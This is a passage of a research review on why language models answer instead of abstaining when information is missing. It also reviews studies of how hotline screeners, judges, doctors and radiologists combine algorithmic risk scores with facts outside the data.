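In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that false statements arise in two stages, the first of which is learning from text. No pattern connects a person's name to their birthday, so a model that has learned how people write about birthdays can produce a plausible date but has no way to work out the right one. They prove that the error rate after this stage should be at least roughly the share of such facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

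Developers then train the model further, partly to stop it from stating falsehoods, and compare versions using standard tests. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

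Some school exams discourage guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and the student has probability p of being right, answering earns p − L(1 − p) points on average. This is above zero only if p/(1 − p) is greater than L. To make answering worthwhile only when confidence is above a threshold t, the examiner should set L = t/(1 − t). For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points.

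| Answer only if confidence is above | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Kalai's group wants tests to state the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can adjust to it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all leading models in late 2025. Each model answered 4,326 short factual questions under rules equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than a program that always printed "I don't know"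 would have done.

The same experiment shows how scoring only on accuracy can lead a developer to reject a safeguard. The safeguard was to have each model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. When the questions did not mention scoring, this lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, but with one point deducted for each error, its average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

These questions mostly test what a model has memorised, while unobserved context concerns the details of a particular case. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues explicitly left hidden context out of their theory. For example, if a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobiles, their definition does not count this as an error. The incentive to guess should still apply when context is hidden, because it depends only on the probability of being right.

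Penalties work only if the model's confidence is roughly right. In the box game, the self-deluded model gives its choice a probability of 1, so it would answer however large the penalty. With a penalty of 3 points, it would forecast a gain of 1 point per game but lose 1 point per game on average.

### Documents that do not settle the question

Many systems now search for relevant documents and pass them to the model along with the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when those documents do not contain enough information. It calls documents *sufficient* if they support a plausible, definite answer. A document saying only that Ali lives in Paris is not sufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It would be sufficient if it added that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend.

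The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label whether the documents for each question were sufficient to answer it. On 115 deliberately difficult examples, its labels matched human ones 93% of the time. They then tested several models of the period on about 1,450 questions from three public datasets. More than half of the questions in one dataset had insufficient documents.

When the documents were insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Supplying documents also made them abstain less overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this fall is desirable, since many of the documents contained the answer. But Joren and colleagues suspect that the presence of any documents may raise a model's confidence.

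Abstaining whenever the documents are insufficient would discard many right answers, since the leading models answered between 35% and 62% of such questions correctly. They had learned some of the answers in training and could guess others with a fair chance of success, as with yes-or-no questions. So a right answer is only weak evidence that a model had the information it needed. The researchers got better results by using both the sufficiency label and the model's own confidence rating to decide when it should answer, which raised accuracy by 2% to 10% on the questions it answered. Training models on examples with the answer "I don't know" worked less well, and the retrained models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

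Under this definition, documents count as sufficient if they support an answer, even a false one. A contract file with a long history of renewals supports a forecast of renewal, so it could pass the test even if a manager had already promised the business to someone else and the file didn't mention it.

### AbstentionBench

Suppose a dog owner asks how much medicine to give the dog. The vet prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, but the owner does not mention the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a test with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, and others rest on a false premise. The ones closest to this report's subject lack a necessary detail about the case. The researchers made some of these by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems.

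A model passed if it avoided a definite answer by expressing doubt or pointing out what was missing. A smaller language model graded the responses and was right on 88% of a sample that people had checked. Across the 20 models, abstention ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Size hardly mattered, as versions of Llama, Meta's open model, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters had about the same average score.

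The researchers compared two *reasoning models*, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before answering, with the ordinary models they were built from. In the most surprising result, the reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They were worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science, where such training helps most with answerable questions. They often invented the missing detail and then solved the completed problem. When the researchers let one model reason for longer, its accuracy on answerable problems rose, but its abstention on unanswerable ones stayed flat or fell.

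Kirichenko and colleagues also followed a family of models through successive stages of training. Early stages improved abstention on most kinds of question but worsened it on questions with missing details, perhaps because the training examples included few such questions. A later stage used a program to check answers and rewarded the correct ones, and abstention fell. The researchers suspect that rewarding correct answers makes a model more likely to give definite ones, much as Kalai's group argues.

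These results fit both explanations, since self-delusion and a reward for guessing each predict that a model will invent a detail and then answer confidently. Studies that change the reward are more informative. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models some credit during training for answering "I don't know". A moderate amount of credit significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that rewarding efficiency also helps. It instructed the models to stop reasoning as soon as they found that information was missing. So at least part of the problem comes from what developers reward, and reasoning models do not have to be bad at abstaining.

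### Results from late 2026

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five language models on complete and incomplete versions of factual questions. The models answered 98.3% of the complete versions, but asked for clarification or declined to answer on about a third of the incomplete ones. Between the complete and incomplete versions, wrong answers fell only from 38.5% to 34.5% of prompts, while right answers fell from 59.9% to 31.8%. Among the questions the models answered, the error rate rose from about 39% to 52%.

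A cleaner comparison uses the 469 cases in which a model answered both versions of the same question. In 97 of them, the model was right on the complete version and wrong on the incomplete one. The reverse happened in only 20.

The models got 28.9% of clear general questions wrong and 67.2% of incomplete specialist questions, the largest contrast in the study. This gap overstates the effect of missing details, because specialist questions were harder anyway. The models got 57.4% of them wrong, compared with 34.0% of general ones. Missing details raised the odds of an error by 12% in the least affected model and roughly doubled them in the most affected.

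### Doubt that does not reach the answer

A model that gives a wrong answer may still have detected the gap. On AbstentionBench, models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but then gave a definite final answer. A prompt that described when to abstain increased abstention without causing many needless refusals. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but still fail to abstain. If so, the remedy could be fairly easy, because developers would only need to use a signal the models already have.

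*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) takes this further with six open models. Earlier work had shown that a simple formula can use a model's *hidden states*, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, to estimate whether a mathematics question is answerable. The new study also covers facts missing from supplied documents, facts that nobody knows, and conversations in which the request is still incomplete. The researchers built a gate that uses the hidden states to detect missing information. On complete tasks, it did nearly as well as a gate that received the correct labels.

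The box game suggests why such a signal might be available. Before the model chooses, it correctly gives each box a probability of 1/2. It becomes falsely certain only after choosing, so a developer gets a more accurate probability by reading the model's confidence beforehand.

But these tests mostly use gaps that a careful reader could spot, such as a dosage question without the dog's weight or a mathematics problem without its opening lines. A model computes its hidden states from its observed features, so the signal would be the same for all thousand contracts in the earlier example. The signal might indicate that forecasts of this kind often depend on facts outside the file, but it could not identify the 100 promised contracts, so the company would have to ask the managers which ones they were.

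## Child-protection hotlines and facts about families

At a child-protection hotline, the person who decides how to handle a report sees a computer's risk score and may also know facts the score misses. Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, have worked this way since August 2016. When someone reports that a child may be in danger, a screener decides whether to *screen in* the report, which sends an investigator to the family, or to screen it out. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives the report a score from 1 to 20.

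*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the tool's first version, which used hundreds of items from county records about the children and adults in a report, including earlier child welfare cases, public benefits, behavioural health and criminal justice. One model estimated the chance that a child would be placed in care outside the home, and another the chance of a further report to the hotline. The screener saw the highest score that either model gave to any child in the report. If the placement score was 18 or more, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in", but a screener could screen it out with a supervisor's approval.

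According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2019), a second version of the tool followed in December 2018. The tool supports decisions on reports that the county may legally dismiss. Some others, such as reports of sexual abuse, require an investigation. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes the score as the probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. According to the department's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the tool is still in use and staff make the decision. The page calls the score an estimate of harm, but court-ordered removal is only a proxy for harm, since a child can suffer abuse that never reaches a judge.

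### What the screener may know

The score's most important omission is the call itself. A teacher may describe a fresh bruise and how the child explained it. Another caller may be fighting the child's mother for custody, which gives him a reason to exaggerate but doesn't make his report false. A grandmother may have moved in last week to look after the children, or a violent former partner may have come back. County records may contain none of this on the day of the call.

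Screeners do not always realise that they have this advantage. In 2022, Anna Kawakami and colleagues published interviews with hotline screeners and observations of their work. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) summarises their findings. Screeners did not follow the tool indiscriminately, but they were unsure which information it had, and only some knew that it had nothing from the call. A screener who thinks the score already includes the caller's story has no reason to adjust for that story.

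Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When their decision differed from the score, they rarely changed it to match, and they said that the algorithm lacked context and put too much weight on history and certain risk factors. They may often have been right, but a worker who is mistaken can give the same explanation. To find out whether workers add information, researchers have to check their decisions against something other than the workers' own explanations.

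### Scores that were wrong by accident

A software fault in Allegheny County made one such comparison possible. After the launch, some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the tool calculated some scores from incorrect inputs. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right. De-Arteaga and colleagues later worked out what each score should have been and checked whether screeners followed the wrong ones. Their data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017 on which screeners had a real choice.

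The screeners responded to the tool. They screened in about 45% of all reports both before and after its launch, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among reports that deserved the mandatory label. They did not rely on the score alone, however. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of the reports whose correct score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. Investigators' later decisions supported the screeners' choices. Among the reports in this range that led to an investigation, the county accepted more than half of the underestimated ones for services, compared with 15% of the rest.

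Screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They screened in 66% of all reports with the mandatory label and 57% of those given it by mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign as clear that screeners noticed overestimates below the highest range of scores.

These results do not establish that the screeners used facts from the calls, because they could also look up the family's records, which the fault had not changed. A screener might have ignored a low score because she had read in the records about three earlier investigations that the tool had counted as zero. These screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who learn the job with the tool would work as well without it.

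### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a similar tool in a large Colorado county. It also gives scores from 1 to 20, based on the estimated chance that a child will go into foster care within two years. A score of 1 means a chance of less than 0.5%, 15 means 14% and 20 means 48%. The tool does not use the current allegation, because the state's servers do not receive the text of new reports. Teams of about five social workers discuss each report and must agree on whether to investigate.

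The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. The team's screen showed the score for about half of the households, chosen at random, and omitted it for the rest. Grimon and Mills linked the children to statewide hospital records. They combined six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate abuse or neglect, including injuries and substance exposure, into a harm index. The table gives the main results, where p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the tool had no effect.

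| | Without the tool | Change with the tool | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index, in standard deviations | 0 | −0.05 | 0.046 |
| Hospital visits for injuries, per child | 0.166 | −0.034 (21% fewer) | 0.068 |
| Children in the worst 1% on the index | 1.5% | −0.9 percentage points | 0.004 |

The reduction in the harm index only just meets the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, and the reduction in injuries misses it. The result for the worst 1% is much clearer, but the researchers had not registered that comparison in advance. The gaps in harm between ethnic and income groups also appeared to narrow, but not significantly.

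The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better among children with similar scores. They were not following the score, since they investigated about 30% of reports with or without the tool and did not investigate high-scoring children more often when they had it. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited after a team had used the tool, compared with 6% otherwise. The children whom those teams decided not to investigate also suffered somewhat less harm afterwards.

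The teams' notes may help explain how this happened. With the tool, teams were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention custody or other children in the family (p = 0.059) and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate" (p = 0.039). Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history, which left them more attention for what had changed. If so, a tool can help people use information that the tool itself lacks. The benefits were concentrated in harder cases, such as those with uncertainty in the notes.

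This explanation is plausible but unproven. Counting words is a crude way to measure what a team thought about, and a program used to predict from the notes whether a team had the tool did only slightly better than guessing. The number may also have mattered less than the reminder to consider the family's past.

The training probably helped too. Workers learned from examples that a clear allegation of sexual abuse needs an investigation even if the child has no history and a low score. They also learned that a long history can produce a high score even when the new allegation does not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect. At the end of the trial, supervisors correctly recalled that the score only summarised history.

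### Reminding people what the model lacks

If training helps because it tells people what a score leaves out, a simple reminder on the screen might help too. The reminder tells people which facts the prediction already includes, so that they adjust only for the rest. For example, a family's earlier reports have already raised the score, so a screener who raises her estimate because of them counts them twice. But the score doesn't include the caller's description of a bruise, so she can raise her estimate for that without double counting.

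Holstein and colleagues tested such reminders with 664 people who predicted house prices, a task chosen because many people know something about it. Each participant saw eight facts about a house and a model's price prediction. The model lacked three of the eight: the rating of the materials and finish, the number of full bathrooms, and the type of heating. Participants practised on 12 houses, seeing the true price after each guess, and then predicted prices for 12 more without feedback. One group received no reminder. Another learned at the start which facts the model lacked. A third group received the same message at the start and again for every house, with the three facts highlighted in yellow.

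Participants who had spent a lot of time browsing homes for sale had tended to ignore the model, and some said it was useless because it lacked information. With constant reminders, their predictions followed a combination of the model's price and the three missing facts much more closely. One participant assumed that the model's price was for an average house, then adjusted it up or down for the bathrooms and finish.

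But the reminders did not improve accuracy by a statistically significant amount. On average, participants' estimates were closer to the true price than the model's by about $17,500 with no reminders, $15,600 with one reminder and $20,200 with constant reminders. Among less experienced participants, a single reminder at the start increased errors. Holstein and colleagues suspect that the reminder made them distrust the model without showing them how to correct it.

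The result was weak partly because people hardly needed the reminders. They had only eight facts on the screen and saw the true price after each practice guess, so even the group without reminders learned to use the bathrooms and the finish. A hotline screener may have hundreds of facts and rarely finds out quickly whether a decision was right, so reminders might help screeners more. But the house-price task was also easier because the missing facts appeared as exact values, whereas a screener has to judge for herself how frightened a caller sounds.

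Heating alone predicts a house's price quite well, but adding it to the model improved accuracy by less than one percentage point, because other facts, such as the age of the house, can provide much of the same information. Someone who raised the price estimate because of good heating could therefore count the same advantage twice, even though the model had no data on heating. The participants avoided this mistake, perhaps because most of the practice houses had the same heating. At a hotline, nobody can test for such overlap if the fact was never recorded.

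### Bail judges who overruled the algorithm

The evidence from American bail hearings is much less favourable to human judgement. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and an algorithm recommends release or detention based on the estimated risk of misconduct. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm in accuracy and fairness.

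*Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of the research, lists details of the current charges and the defendant's mental health among the facts that the judges had and the algorithm did not use. Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of recommendations to detain high-risk ones. Most of them made worse decisions despite this extra information. Sales staff who adjust a computer's forecast run the same risk.

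Some overrides may have had little to do with the defendant. A later paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), found that just before an election, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual behaviour shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little throughout. Defendants' circumstances are unlikely to change with the election calendar, so part of the judges' behaviour probably reflected public pressure.

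These findings do not contradict those from the hotlines, because the studies measured different things. In Allegheny County, many of the overrides that looked good corrected scores that the software had miscalculated, while the bail study measured overrides of an algorithm's ordinary recommendations. The Colorado trial compared teams with and without a tool, and did not test whether each departure from the score was wise. The bail results do show that having more facts does not guarantee better overrides. They also show why an average can mislead, since banning overrides would lose the good judgement of one judge in ten, while allowing them freely would keep the mistakes of the other nine.

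### Outcomes that nobody sees

Any study of overrides is missing some outcomes. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns what he would have done after release. If an investigation changes a family's life, nobody learns what would have happened without it, and if nobody investigates, abuse can stay hidden. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*, because the outcome, or label, exists only for cases that someone selected.

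Suppose 200 defendants have the same risk score. A strict judge releases 100 of them, and 10 go on to miss court or commit a crime. If the judge had released all 200, the misconduct rate could have been anywhere from 5%, if none of the other 100 would have done either, to 55%, if all of them would have. The records are consistent with both extremes, so we can't tell from them whether the judge noticed a real difference between the defendants or detained 100 people needlessly.

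Some statistical corrections estimate the missing outcomes from released defendants who look similar in the data. Holstein and colleagues point out that such corrections assume the people deciding had no relevant information beyond the data. That assumption rules out what a study of side information is trying to measure.

Another common approach compares judges who are assigned similar defendants by chance. Suppose a more lenient judge gets 200 defendants with the same score and releases 150, of whom 30 commit misconduct. If she releases everyone the strict judge would have released and 50 more, those 50 account for about 20 of the 30, a rate of 40%, so the strict judge's doubts about them were justified. The outcomes for the last 50 defendants are still unknown, but the possible misconduct rate for all 200 has narrowed to between 15% and 40%. The comparison becomes unreliable if the judges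 would choose different people to release, which is likely when one of them notices things the other misses. Angelova and colleagues developed their own *quasi-experimental* methods for the bail data, which rely on differences that arise without a planned experiment.

Grimon and Mills avoided much of the problem by using hospital records, which exist whether or not anyone investigated a child. But the law did not allow them to let the algorithm decide alone, so they had to estimate how it would have done. They imagined it choosing the 30% of children with the highest scores and sorted the children in the group without the tool into four sets:

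| | Algorithm would investigate | Algorithm would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Team investigated | Use the actual outcome | Assume the child would have done no worse without an investigation |
| Team did not investigate | Subtract an assumed benefit from the actual harm | Use the actual outcome |

The assumption for children whom only the team investigated favours the algorithm, because it treats those investigations as having done no good. The researchers tried a range of values for the assumed benefit. With realistic values, the teams with the tool did slightly better than the algorithm's best case, but the difference was not statistically significant. The algorithm would probably have done worse in reality than in its best case, which is a reason to keep the teams, but the trial did not test this directly.

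A second check looked at children with a score of 20 whom teams had decided not to investigate. When teams worked without the tool, these children later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so the teams had missed some serious cases. With the tool, the figure was only 0.1, so requiring teams to investigate every child with a score of 20 would have added little benefit.

### When it pays to raise a circumstance

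Besides whether the decision-maker uses extra facts well, there is the question of whether a parent or defendant benefits from being able to mention a circumstance that the form leaves out. Iakovlev and Liang compare a human who sees a few chosen characteristics with an algorithm that sees many fixed ones, and their model gives conditions under which this helps.

In the model, a person has n yes-or-no characteristics, and a function f turns them into the true outcome, y = f(x₁, …, xₙ). The evaluator's verdict is the average of f over all the profiles that fit what she has learned. The *value of context* is the most that the person can gain by choosing a limited number of extra characteristics for her to learn. This value can be large. For example, an arrest record may count heavily against a job applicant until the interviewer learns that he is an environmental activist.

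The gain is small on average if the person has no idea which extra characteristics matter or in which direction, and if a longer list of characteristics does not make the outcome more predictable overall. As an invented example, suppose there are 20 yes-or-no characteristics, and the risk for each possible profile is an independent random draw with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the person reveals two characteristics, 262,144 profiles still fit, and the evaluator has to average over all of them. These averages are almost identical, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 points. The person has 211 ways to reveal up to two characteristics, but even the best choice will usually move the verdict by less than 0.1 points.

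An algorithm that has 18 of the 20 characteristics averages over only four profiles, so its verdicts vary by about 5 points and follow the truth much more closely. That suits someone who wants an accurate verdict, but someone who mainly fears an extreme verdict is better off with the human, whose verdicts stay close to the average. Iakovlev and Liang give the example of a risk-averse worker whose pay depends on the evaluation.

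Raising a circumstance does help when people already know what it means. A patient who lived near Chernobyl during the 1986 nuclear disaster knows that this raises the risk of thyroid disease, and telling the doctor will change the diagnosis no matter how many other facts go unmentioned. Raising a circumstance can also help when only a few facts matter and one conversation can cover them all, or when people know which way each fact shifts the verdict.

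A clear allegation of sexual abuse at a hotline meets the first condition, because the law specifies how to respond. A custody dispute is harder to interpret, since it may explain a false report or be why a parent finally noticed real abuse. Neither De-Arteaga and colleagues nor Grimon and Mills measured which kinds of fact improved decisions. The human in the model also draws correct conclusions from whatever she learns, but the bail study suggests that many people do not. A judge may rightly notice that a defendant seems sincere and still have little idea how much that should change the estimated risk.

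## Radiologists and emergency doctors who know what the algorithm does not

An expert who departs from an algorithm's prediction may know something missing from its data, or she may just be inconsistent. Even if she knows something extra, she may combine it badly with the prediction. Studies of emergency doctors and radiologists have examined these two problems separately, starting with whether doctors know anything the algorithm does not.

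### Two patients with the same record

When someone arrives at an emergency room with bleeding in the stomach or bowel, a doctor has to decide whether to admit them. Many doctors use the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which runs from 0 to 23 and depends on nine items, including blood pressure, pulse and liver disease. According to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. Blood thinners make severe bleeding more likely, but the score doesn't include them. The patient's electronic record may not list them either, especially if the patient has rarely seen a doctor, but an emergency doctor can ask whether the patient takes them.

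In 2023, Alur and colleagues proposed a way to test whether doctors use facts missing from the recorded data. An analyst finds pairs of patients whose recorded data are identical or nearly so. For each pair, the analyst tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the doctor's two decisions, then counts the errors across all the pairs. The analyst repeats this 1,000 times. If the doctor's decisions depend only on the recorded data plus noise, swapping them makes no difference, and the shuffled versions will be right about as often as the real one. If the real decisions beat nearly all the shuffled ones, the doctor must have used something outside the data. Formally, the analyst is testing whether Y ⊥ Ŷ | X, which means that the expert's prediction Ŷ adds no information about the outcome Y once the features X are known.

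The test does not depend on how accurate the expert is overall. The expert in the earlier example is less accurate than the algorithm because she considers only whether X and U are positive or negative, but the test can still detect her side information. In pairs of cases with the same X, she tends to give the higher prediction to the case with the higher outcome. If she considered only whether X is positive, her predictions within a pair would differ only by noise.

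Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with this kind of bleeding between 2014 and 2018. They counted a patient as needing admission if the patient had urgent treatment in hospital to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to be admitted within 30 days. About 42% of patients met this definition.

| Who gets admitted | Share admitted | Admitted, of those who needed it | Sent home, of the rest | Correct decisions |
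|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients the doctors chose | 86% | 99% | 24% | 55% |
| Everyone scoring above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% | 60% |
| Everyone scoring above 2 | 73% | 97% | 43% | 66% |
| Everyone scoring above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% | 79% |

The doctors seem to have known things that the score did not capture, although the table might persuade a hospital manager that the score could replace them. The researchers also examined 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine items. In most pairs, swapping the doctors' decisions would have changed nothing, because the doctors had made the same decision for both patients or both had the same outcome. In 44 pairs, the doctors had admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two needed admission. They had admitted the right patient in 42 of those pairs. The probability of doing that well by guessing is about one in 18 billion.

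So the doctors were almost certainly using something besides the nine items, but not necessarily something only a person could find out. The score leaves out the patient's age, for example, which is in any hospital's computer records. The result may also make the doctors look better than they were, because admission can affect the outcome. Patients can get urgent hospital treatment only if they are admitted, so a patient who needed it but went home is counted only if they died or came back. Alur and colleagues think this matters little here, since a different specialist decides on the treatment and the data show who returned. But the test itself does not account for decisions that change outcomes.

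### Patients who look alike to every available model

Pairing works for nine simple items but not for X-rays, since no two are identical. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, loosen the requirement. The cases in a group can differ, as long as none of the available models can tell which of them will have the outcome. Let F be the set of models that a hospital could realistically use. A group S is *algorithmically indistinguishable* if, for every model f in F,

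|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, and α is a small tolerance. The models can still help sort patients into groups, such as one where 90% are ill and another where 10% are, but their predictions are almost useless within each group.

The method then brings in the expert. Within each group k, it fits a straight line, γₖ + βₖŶ, that predicts the outcome from her judgement. Alur and colleagues prove that for every model f in F,

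Eₖ[(Y − γₖ − βₖŶ)²] + 4 Covₖ(Y, Ŷ)² ≤ Eₖ[(Y − f(X))²] + 2α

The line's average squared error is lower than that of any available model by at least four times the squared covariance between the expert's judgement and the outcome, minus 2α. This is because no model can beat a constant forecast by more than 2α within such a group, while the line beats it by Covₖ(Y, Ŷ)²/Varₖ(Ŷ). This amount is at least 4Covₖ(Y, Ŷ)², since the variance of a number between 0 and 1 is at most 1/4. If the expert knows nothing useful about a group, the covariance is zero, so the slope βₖ is also zero and her judgement does not affect the forecast there.

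The thousand supplier contracts that look the same on file are one such group. Suppose a manager flags exactly the 100 contracts that are promised elsewhere. The covariance between her predictions and the renewals is 0.07, so the theorem guarantees an improvement of 4 × 0.07², or about 0.02. The squared error actually falls from 0.090 to 0.036, an improvement of 0.054.

### When all eight models predicted a collapsed lung

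Alur and colleagues tried the method on 500 chest X-rays and eight leading models from a public competition. The task was to detect a partly or fully collapsed lung. Five radiologists voted on the right answer for each X-ray. Measured against those answers, three other radiologists did about as well overall as the models.

For 148 of the X-rays (29.6%), all eight models predicted a collapsed lung. By the panel's vote, 106 of these patients had one and 42 did not. The reported rates translate into these counts:

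| | Correctly cleared, of 42 | Missed, of 106 | Correct, of 148 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight models | 0 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 18 | 17 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 20 | 29 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 8 | 7 | 107 |

Radiologist 1 correctly cleared 42.9% of the patients whom every model had wrongly labelled as having a collapsed lung. But of the 35 patients this radiologist cleared, 17 did have a collapsed lung according to the panel, so the radiologist made only one more correct call than the models. This radiologist's "clear" therefore lowers the probability of a collapsed lung from 72% to about 49%, which is far from ruling it out. Adjusting the probability this way reduces the squared error in the group from 0.203 to about 0.187. The researchers found a similar pattern for two of four other conditions and had too few cases to judge the remaining two.

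The radiologists had only the X-ray, just as the models did, so the gain came from reading the image in a way that none of the eight models could match, not from knowing facts outside it. A better model might learn to do the same. The mathematics applies whether an expert beats the models in F by knowing a fact outside X or by making better use of X.

The researchers' other experiment did give people more information than the algorithm. People looked at photographs of groups who had just attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. The algorithm had only 33 features from each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. It was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best set of human guessers. But within every subset of photographs that a simple class of models could not tell apart, the human guesses helped to predict success.

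### Which emergency patients need a doctor's opinion

In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) returned to the patients with bleeding to find where a doctor's judgement is useful. They used 2,893 patients for training and 724 for testing. Matching the training patients exactly on the nine items produced 669 groups, most with only a handful of patients, too few for this purpose. So they looked for groups within which no decision tree with at most three yes-or-no questions in a row could predict the outcome, and found seven.

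The doctors' decisions still helped to predict outcomes within these groups. But adding them to the forecasts reduced the average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, which was not statistically significant. One likely reason is that a decision to admit reveals little of what a doctor knows. A cautious doctor may admit both a patient she gives a 20% chance of serious trouble and one she gives a 90% chance. Her probability estimates or written notes might be more useful, and the theory allows for notes, but the study used only the decisions.

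The researchers also considered simple policies under which a hospital could, for each of the seven groups, admit everyone, discharge everyone or let the doctor decide. There are 3⁷ = 2,187 such policies. One of them let doctors decide for only one group and automated 86% of decisions. It admitted 53.6% of the patients who did not need admission, compared with 77.0% under doctors. But it admitted only 97.4% of those who did need it, and guidelines require an automated rule to catch at least 99%. A safer policy automatically admitted only the highest-risk patients, who accounted for 7.6% of decisions. Doctors had admitted all of those patients too, so the policy did exactly as well as they had.

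Under these policies the hospital decides when a doctor's opinion counts, but many doctors decide for themselves when to follow an algorithm. One doctor might ignore it for patients with high blood pressure and another for patients over 65. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur and colleagues show how to build a single algorithm that works nearly as well as possible for all such doctors, as long as their reasons for ignoring it follow simple patterns in the recorded data. The guarantee does not cover a doctor who ignores the algorithm because of something the patient just told her.

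### An experiment with 227 radiologists

A doctor who sees an algorithm's prediction must combine it with her own opinion. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how well radiologists do this. They recruited 227 radiologists to read the X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford University's hospitals. The radiologists always had the X-ray and, depending on the experimental condition, also had an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

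The researchers explained to the radiologists that the AI had learned from 224,316 X-rays and used no patient history. History can matter a great deal, because a cloudy patch on an X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, pneumonia is a likely cause, but without a cough, cancer becomes more likely.

For each patient, the radiologists gave the probability of several medical conditions and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. Radiologists vary greatly in skill, so the researchers mostly compared each radiologist's own results across the experimental conditions. In one version of the experiment, radiologists read the same 60 patients' cases under all four experimental conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones.

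The researchers judged accuracy against the assessments of five experienced chest specialists, who reviewed every patient's X-ray and history. A condition counted as present if the probabilities the specialists gave averaged above 50%. The main results concern two broad categories, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

With the clinical history, the radiologists' probabilities were 4.0% closer to this standard on average. The AI's predictions brought no significant improvement, even though the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists did use the predictions, since the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18.3% when they had them. They also took about 4% longer with the predictions than without them.

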